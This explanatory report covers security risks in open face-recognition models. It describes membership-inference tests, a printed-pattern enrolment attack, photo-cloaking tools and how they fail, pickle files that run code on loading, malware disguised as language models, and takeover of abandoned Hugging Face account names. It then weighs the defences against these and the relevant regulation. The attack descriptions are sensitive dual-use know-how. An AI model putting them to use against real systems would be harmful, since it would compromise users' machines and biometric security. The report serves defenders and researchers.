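A membership inference attack tries to find out whether a particular person's photos were used to train a model. Training pulls together the embeddings of each person's photos, so people in the training set may have more tightly clustered embeddings than other people. The attacker needs several photos of the person and can average the cosine similarity between all pairs of their embeddings. A high average suggests that the person was in the training set.

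In *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition*, Öztürk and Marcel (2026) trained 180 face models to measure how strong this clue is. They tried the average cosine and three other measures of a cluster's shape, then combined all four with a small classifier. The table gives the AUC after 40 passes through the training photos. The AUC here is the chance that a random person from the training set scores higher than a random outsider.

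| People in the training set | Best single measure | All four combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| 50,000 | 0.79–0.86 | 0.85–0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.64–0.73 | 0.68–0.80 |

The size of the training set and the length of training mattered far more than the network's depth or loss function. With 10,000 people, the AUC for the average cosine rose by 0.38 between the fifth and fortieth training passes, so it must have been around 0.6 at the fifth.

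Sandberg's two training sets had about 8,600 and 10,600 people, close to the second row, but the comparison with his files is uncertain. His VGGFace2 run made only about eight passes, but it had so many photos of each person that the network processed an average of nearly 2,900 pictures per identity, against roughly 800 in 40 passes through Öztürk and Marcel's collection. He also used a different loss. The question has little practical importance for these files, since the collections are public and anyone can look up who is in them. It matters more for a checkpoint that a company has fine-tuned on photos it doesn't disclose.

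Earlier tests may have overstated how well tight clustering of a person's photos indicates that the person was in the training data. Öztürk and Marcel took their outsiders, the people not used in training, from the same collection as the training photos. If a tester instead uses outsiders photographed from the side, their photos cluster more loosely because of the pose alone. Öztürk and Marcel estimate that, at 100,000 people, this difference in pose would add 0.26 to the AUC, more than the 0.21 by which training itself raised it above chance.

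Anyone with the weights can run other tests on the network's intermediate results, which may also contain traces of the training photos. Öztürk and Marcel cite one such test that identified individual training photos with up to 90% accuracy. *Inference Attacks Against Face Recognition Model without Classification Layers* (2024) presents an attack for models published without their final layer, so removing that layer is not a reliable safeguard. Regulators could use the same techniques to check whether a company trained on someone's photos without permission. With a large training set, though, an AUC of 0.7 would be weak evidence about any one person.

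### A backdoor at enrolment, with a clean model

An attacker can create something very like a backdoor even with an unaltered model. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* describes the Facial Identity Backdoor Attack. As in Le Roux and colleagues' tests, an insider enrols with a printed pattern on his face so that the system admits others who wear it, but this attack leaves the model and its training data untouched.

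The attack works because face networks depend heavily on a small part of the face. When researchers at Zhejiang University masked the eyes and nose in photos of different people, the embeddings became more alike. They then used open models to compute a pattern that replaces those features with strong artificial ones. Everyone who wears the pattern has the same artificial features, which largely determine the embedding.

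Because both photos contain the pattern, it transfers to other models far better than an ordinary adversarial patch, which has to make one bare face resemble another. A pattern crafted on MobileFace with good-quality photos worked on the five other open models in at least 92% of attempts, compared with 0.2% to 85% for the ordinary patch in the same study. To test commercial services, the researchers crafted patterns on five open models together.

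| Service | Success with digitally added pattern | Successes in 25 attempts with printed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 100% | 24 |
| Face++ | 100% | 24 |
| Alibaba | 99.6% | 14 |
| Tencent | 42.7% | 8 |
| Huawei | 18.6% | 2 |

They also tested three real access-control products with built-in liveness checks, allowing up to three tries per attempt. Out of 25 attempts on each device, the first accepted 13, the second accepted all 25 and the third accepted 5. (The paper prints the first rate as 42%, but 13 out of 25 is 52%.) When the attackers added a face mask, all three devices accepted every attempt, because the mask covered most of what still distinguished one wearer from another. The sample was small, with five insiders and five attackers.

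Experiments on tampered models should use a clean model with the pattern on both faces as the control. One clean model already matched most strangers when they wore Le Roux and colleagues' wave pattern. Clean networks falsely matched bare faces less than 2% of the time throughout the Zhejiang tests, so using bare faces as the control would attribute the pattern's own effects to the backdoor.

An insider who can enrol unsupervised with a pattern on his face has little reason to tamper with a checkpoint, and even perfect verification of the weights would not stop him. Tampering is mainly useful to an attacker who wants to impersonate a chosen person or to avoid wearing anything odd. The Zhejiang team recommends checking for liveness and for patches at enrolment, and asking people to take off face masks. Retraining a model to resist the pattern worked less well. It helped at first, but further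 training ruined the model's ordinary accuracy.

### What openness gives defenders

Open weights also let outsiders examine a recogniser without its maker's permission. A hospital or a journalist can measure a public checkpoint's false match rate on the population they care about, at any threshold and as often as they like. Zehavi and colleagues needed public FaceNet files to demonstrate weight surgery, and the same access lets a user run the rank check that detects its simplest form. Keeping weights secret protects a system less than it appears to, since an attack that relied on another developer's open model succeeded against Amazon's secret one.

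Researchers can also use open models to compare defences. Kim and colleagues crafted their attack on an ordinary ArcFace model, then tested it on a network trained to arrange faces differently from the usual open models. The attack's success rate fell to 0.13%. This is promising but may depend on keeping the second network private, because an attacker with its weights would not have to overcome the same mismatch between models.

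Privacy tools are the most popular argument for openness. *Fawkes* (2020) introduced a program that "cloaks" photos by changing them slightly before their owner posts them online. If a company later collects the cloaked photos, it stores misleading embeddings, and an ordinary photo of the person should no longer match. The program computes the changes using open face models and relies on their effect transferring to the company's model. The paper reported 100% protection against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, but acknowledged that the system was not future-proof. *LowKey* (2021), which introduced a rival tool, sharply criticized those tests, noting that the gallery held only 50 images and that the changes were plainly visible.

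Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) found in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that each tool failed against a newer face recogniser. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially protected users only against the CASIA-WebFace model it uses to compute its changes. An updated version also worked against the VGGFace2 FaceNet, but failed against MagFace, a model from March 2021. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a face recogniser that the team built from CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI.

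A company that knows about cloaking tools can defeat them without waiting for better models. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cloaked public photos with Fawkes and LowKey, then fine-tuned the CASIA-WebFace model on them. Before fine-tuning, the model failed to identify cloaked users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else, but after it, cloaking made no difference. They also trained a detector that recognised cloaked photos with 99.8% precision and recall, so a company could discard those photos and keep a person's ordinary ones. Even one uncloaked photo online greatly weakened the protection.

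Their main argument is that a person has to choose the cloak before posting a photo and can't change it once somebody has copied the file, while the company can apply any later model to the old copy. A model that failed completely when all of a user's photos had the new cloak was wrong only 6% of the time when half of them had the old cloak instead. The team concluded that people need legal protection instead of cloaks. The company's advantage doesn't apply when someone wears a disguise in front of a camera, because the operator has to choose a model first.

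Cloaking still gives some protection in 2026. Han and colleagues computed embeddings from photos with a medium-strength Fawkes cloak and tried to rebuild the faces. Three of the four test models accepted the rebuilt faces only 19% to 47% of the time, down from 66% to 94% without the cloak, but MobileFace still accepted 97%. Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026) note in *AuraMask* that people downloaded Fawkes nearly a million times but seldom kept using it, partly because they disliked how their photos looked. Their own tool disguises the changes as a fashionable photo filter, and participants in a 630-person study found it more acceptable than the older tools.

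The newer tools also need outside testing, and open models make that possible. *FairDeFace* (2025) examined whether such tools protect some demographic groups less than others, and found that this depended more on the tool and the face model than on the test photos. Yahn and colleagues report that their cloak kept a celebrity's other photos from being the closest match about 81% of the time, averaged over six open models. The cloak therefore failed for roughly one photo in five, and that share could rise if someone trained a model to resist it.

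## Malicious files in model repositories, and checks on downloaded weights

Outsiders can test open-source face-recognition models, but anyone can also publish one. Hugging Face gained about 1.4 million new models and datasets in 2025, according to JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026). JFrog, which sells software for storing and scanning such files, is one of several groups that search public repositories for malicious uploads. These groups mostly find code that attacks the user's computer, because their tools look for that and would pass a file whose weights had been altered to stop the model recognising one person.

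### How a weight file can run code

Most PyTorch checkpoints, including the FaceNet copies whose names end in .pt or .pth, use pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Some instructions supply values such as numbers or text, and others name a function in an installed Python library and call it with those values. PyTorch needs such calls because it rebuilds each table of weights by running one of its own functions on the stored numbers.

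Ordinary pickle loading doesn't restrict which functions a file may call, so an attacker only has to add a call to a Python library function that starts programs, deletes files or opens network connections. The call runs with the user's permissions while the file loads. If the attacker leaves the real weights in place, the recogniser still works normally and scores the same on LFW.

Pickle is the most common danger, but JFrog (2025) lists TensorFlow models, the kind Sandberg originally released, among those that can run code when they are loaded or when they make a prediction. TensorFlow's Lambda layer, for example, stores compiled Python as part of the network. Many legitimate models use Lambda layers, so code in a model file does not prove bad intent. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* makes the same point about code inside weights generally.

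PyTorch's main protection is weights-only loading, which accepts only tables of numbers, simple containers and a short list of approved functions. PyTorch made it the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. Esler's newest facenet-pytorch release is older than that, and its stated requirements limit users to PyTorch 2.2.x, so a standard installation apparently still loads weights without the restriction.

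The protection has had two serious flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes one that let a malicious file run commands despite weights-only loading in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier. Ji'an Zhou, who discovered it, noted in the advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* that PyTorch's documentation had called this mode safe, so careful users had relied on it. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and was fixed in version 2.6.0.

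MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) records another flaw, which affects PyTorch versions before 2.10.0. A crafted checkpoint can corrupt the computer's memory during weights-only loading and might then run code. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation when it assessed the flaw in January 2026. Fixes can take a long time to reach users. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, packaged in two releases of that operating system, as still vulnerable.

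Safetensors, a file format from Hugging Face, avoids the problem by storing no instructions. The file starts with a short header that gives the name, number type, dimensions and position of each table of weights. The rest is raw numbers, which the loader copies without executing anything. The loader can still contain programming errors, which is one reason for outside review. *PickleBall* (2025) cites a review of the safetensors library that the security firm Trail of Bits published in 2023.

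A model in the safetensors format may still come with separate Python files that define its network, and some loading software will run them if the user sets an option to trust the uploader's code. FaceNet users can leave this option off, because the network's design is public and their own software can build it. Safetensors also does not protect against altered weights. Weight surgery changes only the values of numbers already in the file, so the altered file is still valid.

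### What repository scans count

Most scanners search a model file for the names of risky functions. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) instead opened each model on an isolated machine and recorded what happened. Their tool, ModelShield, loads the model, gives it made-up input and traces its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting a program. It separates the model's requests from those that PyTorch makes anyway, and reports the model only if its requests form a harmful sequence, such as reading a private key and sending a similar amount of data to an outside address.

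ModelShield scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 on Hugging Face, 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 there. All 41 used pickle or a format built on it. In 22 of them the harmful action happened during loading, and in the other 19 it happened only when the model ran, so a file that loads safely in a test environment may still do harm when the model is run.

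"Malicious" is a broad term here. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, or about one in 50,000 of the Hugging Face models in the spring scan. They don't establish who uploaded the others, but security researchers often publish demonstrations of attacks. In a separate test collection of 84 files its makers had labelled malicious, 16 only printed a message, and others only created files with names like YOUAREHACKED.txt. Continued scanning up to 19 August covered 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, including two pieces of real malware.

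The count of 41 is probably too low. Ali and Case also ran the conventional scanners on 10,000 of the models and checked every alarm by hand. The scanners flagged 565 models, of which eight were malicious. ModelShield had caught five of the eight. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their code ran, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it.

The other 557 alarms were false. A year earlier, JFrog examined every Hugging Face model that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and judged more than 96% of the warnings false. JFrog was promoting its own scanner at the time, but the two results agree closely. Hugging Face also labelled more than 28,000 models "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month, and users who see that many warnings learn to ignore them.

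Ali and Case compared the tools on the 41 models from their own scan and on the labelled collection, which also contained 252 harmless files.

| Scanner | Caught, of 84 files labelled malicious | Wrongly flagged, of 252 harmless files | Caught, of the 41 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 41 |

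ModelShield's perfect score in the last column means little, because it selected the 41 files. Its score of 47 out of 84 reflects the many labelled files that do no harm or could not run on the test machine. The results for ModelScan and PickleScan are more informative, because both did well on an established collection but much worse on new uploads. People who hide malicious code can test it against these public scanners before they publish. Hugging Face uses PickleScan in its own checks, so the absence of a warning on a model's page is only modest reassurance.

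The PickleBall tool makes loading stricter by working out which functions a given library needs and blocking all others. It stopped all 84 files labelled malicious but also refused to load 51 of the 252 harmless ones.

### Where the figure of 400 comes from

Articles on model security often repeat the claim that 400 of more than a million Hugging Face models contained malicious code. Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* credits the figure to "a study by JFrog" but gives no title, date or method.

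JFrog's own publications contain no obvious source for the figure of 400. *Software Supply Chain State of the Union 2025* (2025) describes a roughly 6.5-fold rise in malicious models on Hugging Face during 2024, but its summary and its account of malicious packages give no starting number. The announcement of a JFrog webinar, *Hunting malicious ML models*, repeats the 6.5-fold rise and mentions an analysis of more than 1.5 million models. A news summary, *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, reports that an early JFrog scan flagged around 100 models. Multiplying that count by 6.5 gives about 650, not 400.

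The figure may well be genuine, since its rate of one in 2,500 is close to what Ali and Case measured, but the published sources don't show whether the 400 were working malware, harmless demonstrations or both. JFrog's 2026 report counts 495 malicious models on Hugging Face and describes them as carrying live payloads, such as code that steals passwords or gives an attacker control of the machine. An older academic scan, which Ali and Case summarise, found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700.

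The number of malicious uploads is also a poor measure of harm, as JFrog itself argues from attacks on npm, a repository of JavaScript code. One campaign there used 25 packages and led to more than 2.5 million compromised downloads, while another published about 80,000 packages and did no direct damage to users. A single altered file in a popular face-recognition library could do more harm than hundreds of malicious uploads that nobody uses.

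These figures don't include models with tampered weights. If someone had uploaded a FaceNet model altered to identify two people as the same person, ModelShield would have loaded it, run it on a random image, detected nothing unusual and classified it as clean.

### Malware disguised as models

On 27 March 2026 someone uploaded a model to Hugging Face and presented it as a version of Qwen2, a well-known language model. Its weights should have taken up about 300 MB, but the file was 10.2 kB. Loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's computer. None of the platform's scanners flagged it for three days, and it had 108 downloads by the time Ali and Case found it. Hugging Face removed it within two days of their report. Comparing the file's size with that of the advertised model would have shown that it could not contain the weights.

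Ali and Case found three more pieces of malware that year. One was disguised as a small fine-tuning file, and it collected details about the computer and sent them to outside addresses. Another was disguised as a Llama language model and searched the user's command history for passwords. The third was disguised as a compact text model called MiniLM and had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload. That speed suggests that automated programs made most of the downloads, and the number of human victims is unknown. None of the four was disguised as a face-recognition model.

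Attackers can also target the software used with a model. In 2022 somebody uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI. It had the same name as a PyTorch component. The package gathered information about the computers that installed it and sent data out. Verma and Patel list it among their documented cases. Checking every byte of a FaceNet checkpoint would not have protected a user from it.

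### Taking over an abandoned account name

Programs usually fetch a Hugging Face model by its account name and model name. If the owner deletes the account, anyone can register the account name, upload a different model under the old model name, and wait for existing programs to download it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this "model namespace reuse".

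The takeover is easiest to notice when the original model has disappeared, because programs that need it stop working until the attacker replaces it. It is much harder to notice when the owner has moved the model to a new account, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one and programs keep working. If the owner later deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect ends and users receive the attacker's file without any interruption or error.

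Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered models from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. The team registered one abandoned account name for each service and uploaded models containing a reverse shell. When the team deployed these models from the services' own catalogues, it gained access to the machines running them. It then removed the harmful code. Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now checks its catalogue daily for models whose accounts no longer exist.

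These were demonstrations by researchers, and Unit 42 does not report any criminal use of the method. But a search of GitHub found thousands of projects, some of them well known, that referred to names anyone could have registered. Kaggle also offered several vulnerable models, so a user could receive a replaced file without visiting Hugging Face.

An attacker who can get into a live account may not need an abandoned name. JFrog searched public software files for access tokens, the long passwords that programs use to log in, and found 524 for Hugging Face, of which 454 still worked. Depending on its permissions, such a token can let a stranger change the models in the account.

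### Has anyone used a tampered face model?

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone using deliberately altered face-recognition weights against a working system. In 2024 Unnervik and colleagues wrote that the lack of thorough detection "only allows us to speculate" about whether anyone had carried out backdoor attacks outside the laboratory, and that is still a fair description for face models.

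How much the silence proves depends on how likely a real case would be to come to light. Let p be the probability, before looking for reports, that at least one such case exists, and d the chance that someone would have discovered and published it. If no report appears, the probability becomes

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 20%. The lack of reports lowers the probability to about 2.4% if nine in ten cases would become public, but only to 19.7% if one in fifty would.

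Ali and Case found no malicious models among the 40,000 on ModelScope and Kaggle. At the rate they measured on Hugging Face, there would have been about 16. Chance alone would almost never produce that difference, so the two sites did have fewer uploads of the kind the tool detects.

If someone alters a face model's weights, the chance that the tampering will be discovered and made public is probably very small. Repository scanners don't test how a model treats particular people, and researchers' detectors for this are unreliable. If a camera fails to match a man on a watchlist, the operator usually doesn't know that he walked past. If a gate accepts the wrong traveller and somebody finds out, they would naturally assume it was an ordinary false match. An operator who suspected tampering might not want to publish it.

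Attackers' motives give better reasons to think that such attacks are rare. Malware in a model file is useful against almost anyone who loads it, while a backdoor that hides a particular person is useful only if the cameras that person wants to avoid use that file. An attacker with an accomplice inside the organisation can also enrol with a printed pattern instead of tampering with the model. This could justify a low p for small systems, but the argument is weaker for a border agency or a widely sold product, where one successful attack could be very valuable.

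### Pinned hashes

To pin a hash, a user writes the expected value into a program, which then rejects any file that doesn't match. A match with a full SHA-256 hash proves that the file has the same bytes as the file used to compute the hash. It doesn't show who made that original file or whether it was safe, so the protection depends on how the user obtained the hash. A hash copied from the download page protects the user only weakly, because an intruder who replaces the file can usually edit the page too.

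The best available check on an old file such as Sandberg's is to compare copies with separate histories. If KDE's copy matches one that a university downloaded in 2018, nobody has altered either since their histories diverged, unless the same person altered both. The comparison would miss any earlier tampering, including a backdoor in Sandberg's original upload.

On Hugging Face, users can get most of this benefit by requesting a specific revision of a model instead of the latest one. The revision's identifier is a hash that depends on the repository's contents. Someone who takes over an abandoned name can upload a new model under it but can't in practice give that model the old identifier, so the download fails. Unit 42 recommends requesting a specific revision and, for important systems, also keeping a private copy of the model after checking it.

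Pinning takes little effort, but few model users do it. Verma and Patel write that projects rarely enforce checksums for models. Most of the FaceNet packages don't enforce them.

### Cryptographic signatures

A signature connects a file to a publisher. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a secret key. The user's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. The same public key works for every release, whereas a user who relies on a pinned hash has to find a trustworthy new hash for each version.

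Keeping a secret signing key safe for years is difficult, and losing it causes problems for both the publisher and users. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, removes the need to keep one. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as an email address. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account for a few minutes, long enough to sign, and records the event in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool based on Sigstore in April 2025, and the chip maker NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue. However, Verma and Patel report that publishers rarely sign models and that a signature doesn't always cover the weights.

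A valid signature identifies the account that signed a file but is not evidence of how the model behaves. An attacker could perform weight surgery on the VGGFace2 FaceNet so that it never recognises his accomplice, then open an email account, sign the result and upload it as an improved version. The user's software would correctly confirm that the files match the manifest and that this account signed it, even though the model would still fail to recognise the accomplice.

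A signature check helps only if the user already knows whose signature to expect and has a reason to trust that person. Sandberg's 2018 front page for FaceNet has no signature. If a library's maintainer signed a copy of the weights in 2026, the signature would show which file the maintainer had then, but not whether it matched the one Sandberg uploaded in 2018. Users could still use the signature to detect later changes.

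Signatures are most useful when an intruder has stolen a publisher's Hugging Face token. The intruder can use the token to replace the model, but can't sign the replacement as the publisher without also breaking into the account the publisher uses for signing. This protection only works if the user's software rejects unsigned files, because otherwise the intruder can leave the signature out.

### Lists of components

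A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the parts in a program. SBOMs for AI also list the model and its data. SPDX 3.0, a common standard for such lists, has fields for a model's name, version and authors, the origin and licences of its datasets, and the software it needs.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) shows only what its author declared. The entry "FaceNet, Inception-ResNet-v1, trained on VGGFace2" would describe both Sandberg's file and a tampered copy. Verma and Patel therefore consider SBOMs unsuited to finding backdoors. They propose a fuller standard that adds hashes of the weights, a history of fine-tuning and the results of tests for hidden behaviour. The hashes would link the description to one specific file, but the fine-tuning history would still depend on the author's honesty.

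When a problem is discovered in a component from elsewhere, an organisation with a component list can find the affected systems without searching each one by hand. When the weights-only flaw became public in January 2026, an organisation with good lists could find every system that ran an affected version of PyTorch. It could also find every model derived from MS-Celeb-1M, or every product containing a file newly shown to be malicious.

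It is hard to know how many organisations could trace a face-recognition checkpoint to its source. JFrog's 2026 report includes a survey of 1,508 security and software professionals in eight countries. While 59% said their organisation had full visibility of where its production software came from, 48% needed a week or more to produce proof for an audit. Certified governance of models was claimed by 97%, which JFrog itself doubts. The survey doesn't answer the question for face-recognition models, because respondents were describing their own employers and the questions covered software and AI models in general.

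### Retraining and second models

An organisation that distrusts a downloaded FaceNet model can train its own. It then knows the history of the weights it uses, although the downloaded file remains unverified. Sandberg needed only one graphics card for training, so the cost is modest for a company that sells access-control systems.

The benefit of retraining a model depends on who controls the training. Unnervik and colleagues list four ways a backdoor can get in: a rented computer controlled by someone else, a dataset from an outside party, a pretrained model, and a dishonest member of the development team. Training from random weights on one's own machine removes the risks from the rented computer and the pretrained model, but not those from the dataset and the team. VGGFace2's terms of use may also not allow a commercial product. Retraining is presumably uncommon, since most people download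 weights to avoid it.

Running an independent second model checks the first model's decisions rather than its files. This works without knowing how a backdoor got in, so it is the only one of these checks that can detect a backdoor that was already in the original weights. The error rates in the pairing experiments and the risk that both models derive from the same earlier model limit what it can prove. There are no figures on how many operators use it.

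### Which check stops which attack

The table shows how the checks apply to four attacks. An "improved" copy here means an edited file that the editor publishes openly under their own name.

| Check | File swapped on the server or in transit | Poisoned original | Edited copy published as an improvement | Code that runs on loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned hash | Detects it, if the hash is older than the swap | Passes it | Passes it, if the user pinned the edited copy | Detects it only if someone added the code later |
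| Publisher's signature | Detects it, if the user knows whose signature to expect | Passes it | Passes it, but shows that the signer is not the original author | Detects it only if someone other than the signer added the code |
| Component list | Detects it only if the list includes a trusted hash | Passes it | May name the original model, if the editor is honest | Passes it, but helps find affected systems later |
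| Weights-only loading or safetensors | Blocks added code, not altered weights | Passes it | Passes it | Blocks it, apart from flaws in the loader |
| Retraining from known data | Avoids the file | Avoids it, unless the photos are poisoned | Avoids the file | Avoids the file |
| Independent second model | May reveal it when someone uses the backdoor | May reveal it when someone uses the backdoor | May reveal it, unless both models share the backdoor | No protection |

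Hashes, signatures and safe loading take little effort and protect well against swapped files and hidden code. They do very little against a poisoned original or an edited copy, because in both cases the file is exactly what its publisher meant to release. Users then have to rely on laborious or unreliable methods, or judge whether to trust the person who made the file. There is a reasonable basis for trusting Sandberg, an identifiable engineer who published his code, his training commands and his disappointing results, but not for trusting an anonymous account with no history, even if its model has a better LFW score.

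### What NIST and the EU AI Act ask for

NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations keep monitoring the pretrained models they build on, have policies for the risks of third-party software and data, and plan for failures in outside components. A more technical 2025 NIST report on attacks against machine learning recommends scanning model files for vulnerabilities and using safe formats such as safetensors. It also suggests that dataset providers publish hashes for downloaders to check. These steps match the low-effort checks in the table, and an organisation could follow all of them and still install a FaceNet model that has been altered to treat two people as the same person.

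The EU AI Act classes remote biometric identification, such as searching for faces in a crowd, as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must take suitable measures against attacks on their training data (data poisoning) and on pretrained components (model poisoning). The Act doesn't prescribe a particular test, and no existing test can show conclusively whether data or a model has been poisoned. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

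The responsibility falls on whoever builds the system. The Act requires suppliers of components to help the provider of a high-risk system under a written agreement, but exempts most people who publish free and open-source components. Neither Sandberg nor Esler would therefore have this duty to a company that put their weights into a surveillance product. An agency that builds its own system around a downloaded FaceNet and puts it into service under its own name counts as the provider and has to meet the provider's duties.

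Organisations that only use a high-risk system must follow its instructions, monitor how it performs and keep its logs for at least six months. If the logs include the photos or links to them, an investigator could run the same faces through an unrelated model after a suspected attack. For remote identification, the Act also generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border work. Two attentive people would probably notice if the system matched a suspect to someone who looks nothing like him, but they couldn't notice that it had failed to match someone, because they would have no match to review.

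The high-risk category for remote identification excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as gates that compare travellers with their passport photos. A backdoor that makes a model treat two people as the same person would be most useful at these gates.
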